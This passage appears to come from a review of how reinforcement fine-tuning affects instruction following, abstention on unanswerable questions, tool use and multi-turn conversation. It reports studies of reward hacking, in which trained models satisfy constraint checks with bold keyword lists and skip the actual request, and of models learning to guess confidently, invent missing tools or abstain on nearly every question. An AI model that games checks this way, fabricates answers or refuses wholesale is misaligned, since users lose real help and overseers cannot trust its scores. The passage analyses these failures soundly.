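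The comparison is still imperfect. A model that naturally writes ten sentences satisfies "at most 30" every time, and GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group succeeds. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from training instructions that were too easy to teach anything. The wider range also included the test values, so its success shows that variety does no harm, but not whether a model can extrapolate.

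In other experiments, adding more IFEval constraint templates to the 29 from IFTrain raised the IFEval score, which was highest with all 25, but made less difference on IFBench. Putting more constraints in each training prompt helped on both benchmarks. Training with up to five or six worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

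Pyatkin and colleagues also left whole categories of constraints out of training. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints, and hardly at all without those on capital letters or on detectable formats, such as a set number of bullet points. The starting model already satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capital letters, against 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had less room to improve on format and capital letters. The small drops therefore may not show that these two skills transfer easily from other training.

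Comparing training methods is more informative about RFT itself. With the same prompts and checking functions, GRPO beat a further round of DPO by 10.0 points on IFEval (89.65% against 79.67%), but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), a difference well within chance for 300 prompts. In that run, the advantage of reinforcement learning was almost entirely on IFEval, whose constraints were in the training data.

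### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the request

The model lost 12.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses to ordinary requests. This was more than a third of its score, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the losses on other benchmarks as slight.

One example of the problem is a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a decent recipe but break the rule, whereas models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. A worse case is a mathematics problem about the price of flowers, with added requirements for certain keywords, highlighting and at least 972 words. One overtrained model just repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem. The verifier can still score such a response highly, because the reward counts only the constraints satisfied, not whether the problem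 was solved.

To measure this, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered the request with the constraint removed. The starting model's responses received higher ratings than the trained model's. This test has a weakness, because some loss of quality is unavoidable when a model follows the user's constraint. A recipe without repeated words, for example, will be a poor recipe however skilled the writer.

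Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, separated the quality lost by obeying a constraint from the rest of the loss. They trained Tülu 3 and two Qwen3 models, each Qwen3 model both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over these five settings, IF-RLVR raised the IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. On prompts where a model satisfied the constraint both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points. The models had already satisfied these constraints with better answers before training, so the constraints themselves can't explain this loss.

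The same problem makes current IFBench scores hard to interpret. The 2025 results are out of date, and xAI's Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%. But the ranking differs from rankings of general ability. In May 2026, Ai2, which created IFBench, reported scores between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index.

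Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, answered one request with a full explanation. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfies the constraint, but the judges' average rating fell from 9.33 to 2.00. These models differ in far more than their RFT, so the pattern doesn't show what caused it. The open OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison, since their developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version obeyed more constraints and gave worse answers, though its training also covered other tasks.

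### Putting quality back into the reward

The remedy that Pyatkin and colleagues propose is to add a reward model. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If satisfying a single constraint is worth 1, a good response that satisfies it gets 2, and a page of repeated keywords that satisfies it gets 0.5. An excellent response that breaks the constraint gets 0, so it still scores lower than the page of keywords.

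The model trained this way scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which recovers most of the loss. Pyatkin and colleagues say that it scored "slightly lower" on instruction following. That description fits IFEval, where it reached 86.1% and kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points gained. On IFBench it reached only 30% and kept 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained, so it lost about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints. They tried only one threshold and one pair of bonuses, so a better balance may exist.

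A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Yoon and colleagues tried several strengths on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The penalty that fully preserved response quality also left the IFBench score at 23.0%, barely above the original 22.2%.

Their own method, CALIF, uses the starting model as a rough guide to quality. It measures how likely the starting model would have been to write a response y if it had seen only the request x, without the constraint:

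$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the average log-probability per token under the starting model, π_ref. Rewarding a high value alone fails because repetitive text is very predictable and so scores high. When Yoon and colleagues tried it, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore adds a bonus of 0.1 when a response satisfies at least one constraint and its ℓ falls between two limits. To set these limits, the starting model answers each prompt before training, once with the constraint and once without it, and the values of ℓ for these two answers become the lower and upper limits. A response below the lower limit keeps only its ordinary reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

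Over the five settings, CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59, just above its starting value. It kept 7.7 of the 18.0 points that plain IF-RLVR had gained. Both remedies give up more than half of the gain on new constraints, but the loss to users is probably smaller, because some of the original gain came from responses like the page of keywords, which are of no use to them.

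### Instructions that no program can check

IFBench tests new constraints, but a program can still check all of them. Requests for a friendly tone or an answer that a beginner can follow can't be checked that way. Yoon and colleagues tested this kind of instruction with three benchmarks that use written criteria and, mostly, language models as judges. The next table gives some of their results for Tülu 3.

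| Measure | Starting model | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexBench, format | 51.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| ComplexBench, wording | 58.5 | 54.2 | 63.8 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | 60.8 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| AdvancedIF, criteria met | 70.4 | 65.6 | 73.3 |

IF-RLVR improved results on format, which most resembles the training constraints, but worsened them on the other three measures. Across all five settings and nine measures, it improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons, compared with 40 for CALIF. However, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on six of nine measures after IF-RLVR when it reasoned before answering. Training on checkable constraints can evidently help with other constraints, but it is unlikely to help a small model that answers directly.

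A more direct approach is to reward the model for following instructions that a program can't check. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge all other constraints, such as those on style. The code and QwQ-32B each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two. The 22,000 training prompts had an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints needed QwQ-32B.

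The combined reward raised the IFEval score of a pre-DPO version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5%. On CFBench, which covers a broad range of constraints, the score rose from 63% to 72%. When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and rewarded only what code could check, the IFEval score still rose, to 74.7%, but the CFBench score fell from 63% to 59%. Training with code checks alone thus again lowered performance outside the list, though by a fairly small amount. With the judge alone, the model reached 76.2% on IFEval and 73% on CFBench.

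Peng and colleagues conclude that their method leaves general abilities intact, and their model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. This doesn't contradict the loss that Pyatkin and colleagues found, because Pyatkin's starting model had already been through DPO and had a good chat score, while Peng's had not been through DPO and had a low one. In the same tests, the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9.

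The judge is also unreliable and requires a lot of compute. In a preliminary test with pairs of responses, QwQ-32B identified the one that better followed an uncheckable constraint 48.1% of the time, although ties may account for many of the failures. During training it occupied eight high-end GPUs, and computing rewards took about 80% of each step. Training with a smaller judge, which needed one GPU, produced a model that scored 80.0% on IFEval and 70% on CFBench.

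Lists of checkable constraints are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python code can check. These lists may lack constraints that would be easy to add. According to *LIFT* (2026), IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response, while a real user might want only the second paragraph to be short.

### Training that rewards no instructions at all

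RFT for mathematics usually rewards the final answer, regardless of whether the response follows the user's other instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with added constraints, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. The best of 23 reasoning models satisfied all of a prompt's constraints only 50.7% of the time.

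The scores on that list are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. The seven models that learned to reason purely by imitation scored between 17% and 43%, which is within the 8% to 51% range of the other sixteen. The models also differ in size, origin and earlier training, any of which could affect the scores more than reinforcement learning does.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained four Qwen2.5 models themselves, making three versions of each. The first learned by imitating solutions from QwQ-32B, a process known as distillation. The second went through distillation and then RFT, and the third went through RFT alone. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each version satisfied every constraint.

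| Starting model | Before | Distillation | Distillation, then RFT | RFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that both RFT and distillation make models worse at following instructions. The evidence for RFT comes mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 5.5 points after RFT alone, a little over twice the standard error. The other three lost between two and eight prompts out of 420. Distillation did more harm than RFT in three of the four models, and adding RFT afterwards changed almost nothing. All four models also followed so few constraints at the start that their scores could not fall far. A small extra reward for using the expected reasoning markers brought Qwen2.5-7B back to 14.5%, but reduced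 its improvement in mathematics.

Long reasoning may be part of the explanation, whatever training produced it. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step lowered most of their IFEval scores. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0% with no change to its weights. The models often planned the content carefully but then missed a simple rule, or broke one by adding a helpful explanation.

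When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy on the mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had previously failed to follow, so its failures look more like failing to apply a skill than having lost it.

However, reasoning doesn't always make models worse at following instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR to a Qwen2.5 model that had only been pre-trained, using a template that told it to reason first. It reached 53.7% on IFBench, while the instruction-tuned version, trained without that template, reached 45.9%. The two runs differed in other ways too, including the length limit, but both rewarded the model for obeying the constraints, whereas MathIF's training runs rewarded the mathematics. After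 training, the pre-trained model scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so it would have been poor at conversation despite its good IFBench result.

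## Answerable questions in training, unanswerable or ambiguous ones in use

Following instructions doesn't help when the request has no answer. A dog owner whose vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram might ask a chatbot how much to give, but forget to mention the dog's weight. Any definite dose would be a guess. The chatbot should abstain, which here means pointing out that the weight is missing, asking for it, or at least admitting uncertainty. RFT datasets usually contain no unanswerable questions, and training only on answerable ones can make models abstain less often. In the clearest measurement so far, a model declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before RFT and only 8% after.

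### Why guessing pays

When every training question has an answer, abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1 and the model has a probability q of being right, a guess scores q on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even when q is only 0.01.

When the scorer gives abstentions and wrong answers the same reward, GRPO penalises both equally. If one of eight rollouts is correct, five are wrong and two end with "I don't know", the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38. The update lowers the probability of "I don't know" as well as that of the wrong numbers. If no rollout is correct, there is no update. Training therefore never favours abstention, and it discourages abstention on exactly the questions the model can sometimes solve.

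Abstaining is a mistake on answerable questions, but the harm comes from how models generalise this to faulty ones. If the training set has no faulty questions, a model that abstains only on faulty questions earns the same reward as one that never abstains, so the objective can't distinguish them. Similarly, training on a single template that asks for boxed answers can't distinguish a model that always boxes its answer from one that follows the instructions.

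### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with PPO for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two had already been instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They also built a set of unanswerable problems, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways. The examples below come from their instructions to o3-mini.

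| Change | Original problem | Unanswerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Suzanne's parents pledge money for each kilometre of a 5-kilometre race | The length of the race is missing |
| Make key information vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
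| Ask about something absent | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share marbles; how many does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? |
| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | "How?" |

The test used 246 human-verified SUM problems, 600 word problems from the existing human-labelled set UMWP, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

All four models refused less often after RFT on all three sets. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 30% to 8%, and a fall of 22 points on 600 questions is far too large to be chance. After RFT, nine of the twelve refusal rates were 2% or lower, and the highest was 16%. Song and colleagues report reductions of more than 80%, but these are relative to low starting rates. Averaged over the three sets, the models refused at most about a fifth of the questions before training, so RFT removed most of a fairly weak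 ability.

One SUM example shows how a plausible wrong answer arises. In the original problem, somebody writes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the problem asks for the erased number, which is 7. The SUM version leaves out "starting with 1", so the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. The model trained with ordinary RFT assumed that there were 18 integers on the board, did the algebra correctly and answered 37.

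Unusually, every test prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know." in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer, and only that exact reply counted as a refusal. A response that explained what was missing but put something else in the box counted as a failure. Ordinary users don't add such an instruction, so refusals in that form would presumably be rarer in use. The instruction may also have increased the measured drop in refusals. If it accompanied the ordinary training problems too, as the description implies, the model saw it for 200 steps and was never rewarded for replying "I don't know." Training without the instruction would discourage that reply less directly.

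### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that doesn't depend on one phrase. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary context or are unclear about what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. A language model judged whether each response abstained, counting a clear caveat or a request for clarification as abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

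The study's best-known result is that reasoning training lowered recall by an average of 24 percentage points across two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 46%, against 66% for the Llama model it started from, and s1.1 scored 43%, against 71% for its Qwen2.5 starting model. Both reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on other models' written reasoning, so the scores don't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning, although the imitated reasoning may have passed on habits that reinforcement learning had created.

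The direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training.

| Tülu 3 version | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| After DPO | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| After RLVR | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |

RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. These drops are small compared with both the 10 points that DPO had just added and the possible measurement error, though Kirichenko and colleagues call them a surprising degradation. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of responses, so a slight change in how the model phrases its caveats could move the score by a point or two. Tülu's training data also included the training half of one of the 20 datasets, which makes its scores less representative of new questions.

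Reinforcement learning caused a large loss of abstention in one study and hardly any in the other. Offering "I don't know" as an option in every training prompt may explain part of the difference. Tülu's RLVR stage also mixed mathematics with ordinary instructions, and its starting model had already learned from a wide range of examples, including some that taught it when not to comply. No one has tested these explanations directly. Developers can't assume that RFT will eliminate abstention, but checking whether it has would take little effort.

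Reasoning seems to harm abstention somewhat, whatever training produced it. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention on UMWP got worse. The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without much unnecessary abstention, which suggests that the models had some ability to abstain that they weren't using.

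The models in that study, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer open models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1. Although the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, each reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned versions. They conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. That is plausible, but companies often train the two versions of a model on different data throughout, so a before-and-after comparison such as Tülu's would be stronger evidence. The study also doesn't show how the leading commercial models of 2026 behave.

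### Tasks that need a missing tool

An agent, a model that can call external programs, faces the same problem when a task needs a tool it doesn't have. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with 296 tools and two queries for each, one with no tools available and one with only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both cases is to say that the task is impossible. A language model judged whether the agent instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

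Researchers used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, a collection of tool-use tasks. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RFT without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
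| RFT with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model's general skill with tools improved at the same time, with the reasoning version scoring 23.5% on a separate multi-turn tool-use test, up from 13.6%. Its scores on two instruction-following benchmarks fell by less than three points, so a general loss of instruction-following ability can't explain the result. Training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also raised the hallucination rates, so overfitting to tool calls is an incomplete explanation.

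Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in hallucinations to the reasoning step rather than to reinforcement learning itself. The training runs with and without reasoning used the same data, reward and settings. But the version without reasoning learned much less, gaining 0.06 in reward compared with 0.23, so its hallucinations may have risen less partly because the model changed less. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because hallucinations without a tool rose about eight times as much in the reasoning version, while the reward rose about four times as much.

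Switching reasoning on in a finished model gives a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in 36.2% of cases without reasoning and 56.8% with it. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter version rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%. Without any tool, both models' rates stayed below 9%. Reasoning can evidently make the problem worse in a finished model, but these increases are much smaller than the one RFT with reasoning produced.

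Telling the trained agent not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, lowering the rate without a tool from 90.2% to 87.5%. A further round of DPO helped more. It trained the agent to admit when the tool was missing and to call it correctly when it was there, so that the agent wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the SynTool reward also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. After DPO, the agent kept about half of its reward gain from RFT and still invented or misused tools more often than the starting model.

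### Putting unanswerable questions into training

The obvious remedy is to train on unanswerable questions and reward abstention on them. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with problems from SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else.

The next table compares ordinary RFT with RFT on the mixed collection. Each cell gives the percentage without SUM problems, then with them. The first three score columns show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two show accuracy on answerable ones.

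| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | GSM8K | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

For the three larger models, refusal rates rose far above their levels before any RFT, with a modest loss of accuracy on math problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost seven points on AMC23, or about three of the competition's 40 problems. Its five-point loss on GSM8K is firmer evidence of a real decline, because that test has 1,320 problems.

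The remedy barely worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still refused only 1% of SUM problems. When 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, its average refusal rate rose to about 90%. The small model may have needed more unanswerable problems because it almost never wrote "I don't know" and so was rarely rewarded for it.

Song and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal directly. They report only accuracy on the answerable benchmarks, where a needless "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong number, so some or all of the GSM8K loss could come from the model refusing problems it used to solve. The 99% on SelfAware is even harder to interpret, since a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Song and colleagues take the 99% as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but showing that would require testing them on a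 matching set of answerable factual questions.

Errors in SUM could also encourage needless refusals. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and agreed only moderately on which were unanswerable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After discussing their disagreements, they judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct. If the same rate holds for the training set, about one in eight of its "unanswerable" problems was faulty, and training rewarded the model for refusing any of these that still had an answer.

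### When abstaining pays under the new reward

The reward implies an exact rule. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, given everything the model can detect about it, and let q be the chance that the model's answer is right if the question is answerable. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q. Abstaining is therefore the better choice when

$$u>(1-u)\,q,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad u>\frac{q}{1+q}$$

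The model should abstain when the probability that the question is unanswerable, u, exceeds the probability that it is answerable and the model gets it right, (1 − u)q. With q = 0.5, the threshold for u is one third. If u is 0.3, answering earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average and abstaining earns 0.30, so the model should answer. If u is 0.4, answering earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and abstaining earns 0.40, so it should abstain.

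The rule also predicts that adding too many unanswerable questions will make a model abstain too often. If the model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, u is the unanswerable share of the training set. With a 10% share, the model should abstain only on problems where its chance of being right is below 0.11. With 30%, that threshold rises to 0.43. With 50%, answering can never earn more than abstaining, even for a model that solves every answerable problem.

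Real models can detect some of the faults and, as expected, the effect on them was weaker than this. When Song and colleagues raised the share of faulty problems from 0% to 50%, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, probably because it was better at telling faulty problems from hard ones.

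If the model can see that a question is answerable, any guess still has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. The reward therefore trains a model to notice faulty questions, but gives it no incentive to admit ignorance when a sound question is too hard.

This reward also ignores the model's explanation. In the blackboard example, the model trained with SUM correctly replied "I don't know", but its reason was that infinitely many combinations would fit, when only four do. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that takes the explanation into account. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a verifier confirms that it has identified what is missing. If a correct answer earns 1, a model that can abstain but can't say why should now abstain only when 0.3u > (1 − u)q. At q = 0.5, that raises the threshold for u from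 0.33 to 0.63, so a blanket "I don't know" maximizes expected reward much less often. A model trained with this reward would also tell the dog's owner that the weight is missing, but rewarding it for asking for the weight and using the reply requires a conversation of more than one turn.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A different reward gives a model a reason to abstain on hard questions too. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If p is the overall chance that the answer will be right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

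$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. In the earlier example with q = 0.5 and u = 0.3, p is 0.35, so this reward favours abstaining even at λ = 1, whereas the SUM reward favoured answering. The λ reward can also be used with a collection in which every question has an answer.

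*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL as using a penalty of λ = 1 and Reinforced Hesitation as training a separate model for each value of λ. Needing several models is a practical drawback. A wrong answer about a drug dose is much worse than no answer, while a wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session does almost no harm. Training with a fixed penalty builds one of these standards into the model's weights.

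Some recipes adjust the reward for abstaining instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward a for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at (1 + a)/2. *TIAR* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed. The reward is 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. The break-even point is still 0.5, so this changes how strongly the model is pushed toward answering or abstaining, but not when it should abstain.

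The larger problem is that a model can learn to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to early training, when many groups of rollouts contain no correct answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are wrong and earn −1, and the eighth abstains and earns 0. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get. Abstaining therefore becomes more common before training has shown which questions the model could learn to solve. Once all eight rollouts abstain, their rewards are equal, so learning stops.

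Making the reward for abstention small doesn't solve this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining produces the same advantages as a reward of 1. This probably explains why, in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for refusing ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data didn't work well either. An agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of all questions, while one that first had supervised fine-tuning kept answering the unanswerable ones. Song's 10% remedy may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

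*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a rule for when answering survives RFT. Suppose an answer that passes a check gets a reward of r, a safe alternative such as "I don't know" gets b, and the model's answers pass with probability p before RFT. Answering should then survive when pr/b > 1. The rule also covers a penalty for wrong answers, because adding λ to every reward doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 1 for a passing answer, 0 for the safe alternative and −λ for a failing answer become 1 + λ, λ and 0, so the condition becomes p > λ/(1 + λ). This is the same threshold as before, but applied to the model's average accuracy over the whole training set.

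The rule uses the model's average accuracy on the problems it answers, which is much cruder than judging each question separately. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment on school mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the critical penalty, above which the rule predicts collapse, was about 2.3. With a penalty of 3, an ideal model would still answer the problems it was more than 75% sure of. The rule predicts that the trained model will instead gradually stop answering even the easy problems. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, most of them about judging programs or logical proofs, and no run with a penalty below the critical value collapsed. Some runs with a penalty slightly above it also survived, because the model's accuracy improved before it had stopped answering.

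They suggest starting with rewards that clearly favor answering and raising the relative value of the safe option only once accuracy has improved. In one of the logic settings, this kept honest answers at 67% or more in three runs, while runs that used the same reward ratio from the start never ended above 47%. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They note that the division moves the threshold, so the exact figure may not hold for developers using the standard algorithm.

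### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of that text to detect that something was missing. In a small experiment, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question and recognised the unanswerable ones well above chance.

Their reward, SURE, therefore penalises whatever the model writes after it has first noticed the gap:

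$$r=0.5+0.5\,\text{acc}-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information, as identified by a second language model. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 5, reasons for 20 sentences in total and then abstains, it receives a reward of 0.63. If it stops after 8 sentences, it receives 0.81. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but when the researchers checked for this, they found that the reasoning got shorter while k stayed about the same or fell.

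In four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the training raised recall on questions that called for abstention by about 15 to 18 points on average (the abstract and the results section give slightly different figures). It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by three points and shortened the reasoning by 44%. A simpler penalty on total length shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by nine points.

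The title attributes the improvement in abstention to efficient reasoning, but the evidence for that is weak. Rewarding accuracy alone, without an efficiency term, also improved abstention in all four models and lowered accuracy by only two points. All the runs used the same training collection, in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, so the improvement probably comes mainly from rewarding abstention on those questions. The efficiency term clearly reduces computation. On unanswerable questions, average reasoning length fell from 1,261 tokens to 591 with SURE, but only to 1,170 with the accuracy reward.

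With 60% unanswerable questions, a model that always abstained would be right more often than one that never did. These models kept answering, with only a small loss of accuracy, so they must have learned to tell the two kinds of question apart, at least on test questions from the same two benchmarks as their training data and with a prompt that warned of missing information. The result does not show whether, without that warning, they would also notice that a dog's weight was missing.

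## Complete requests and simulated users in training, real conversations in use

A dog owner may ask a chatbot for a dose, forget to mention the animal's weight, and give it in the next message. The chatbot should then work out the dose, but the usual single-turn recipe trains models only on complete requests, so they get no practice at this. Fifteen models from 2025 and earlier lost an average of 39% of their performance when they received the same task in pieces rather than all at once. Developers who do train on conversations can't employ a person for every rollout, so they use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. In a later study with 283 people, RFT against the most common kind of simulator produced an assistant that people liked no better than the original model.

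### The same task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into "shards", small pieces that together contain the same information. In one school problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The sharded version first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, which comes last in the original order. A model that answers before getting the melting rate will probably say three hours.

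GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose the shard that best fitted the conversation, rephrased it and revealed nothing else. A program scored each answer the tested model proposed, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. A model could therefore give several wrong answers and still get full credit.

Splitting a task might lose information or make the wording awkward, so in a control condition the model received all the shards at once as a bulleted list. The next table shows scores averaged over the tested models, with ten runs per task in each condition.

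| Task | Original request | All shards at once | One shard per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for data tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

With the bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original performance on average, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues summarise the main result as a fall from 90% to 65%, but their detailed results show a larger fall on the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, from an average of 84% to 49%. Each of the fifteen models lost between 34% and 50% of its single-turn performance, and the strongest lost about the same share as the weakest.

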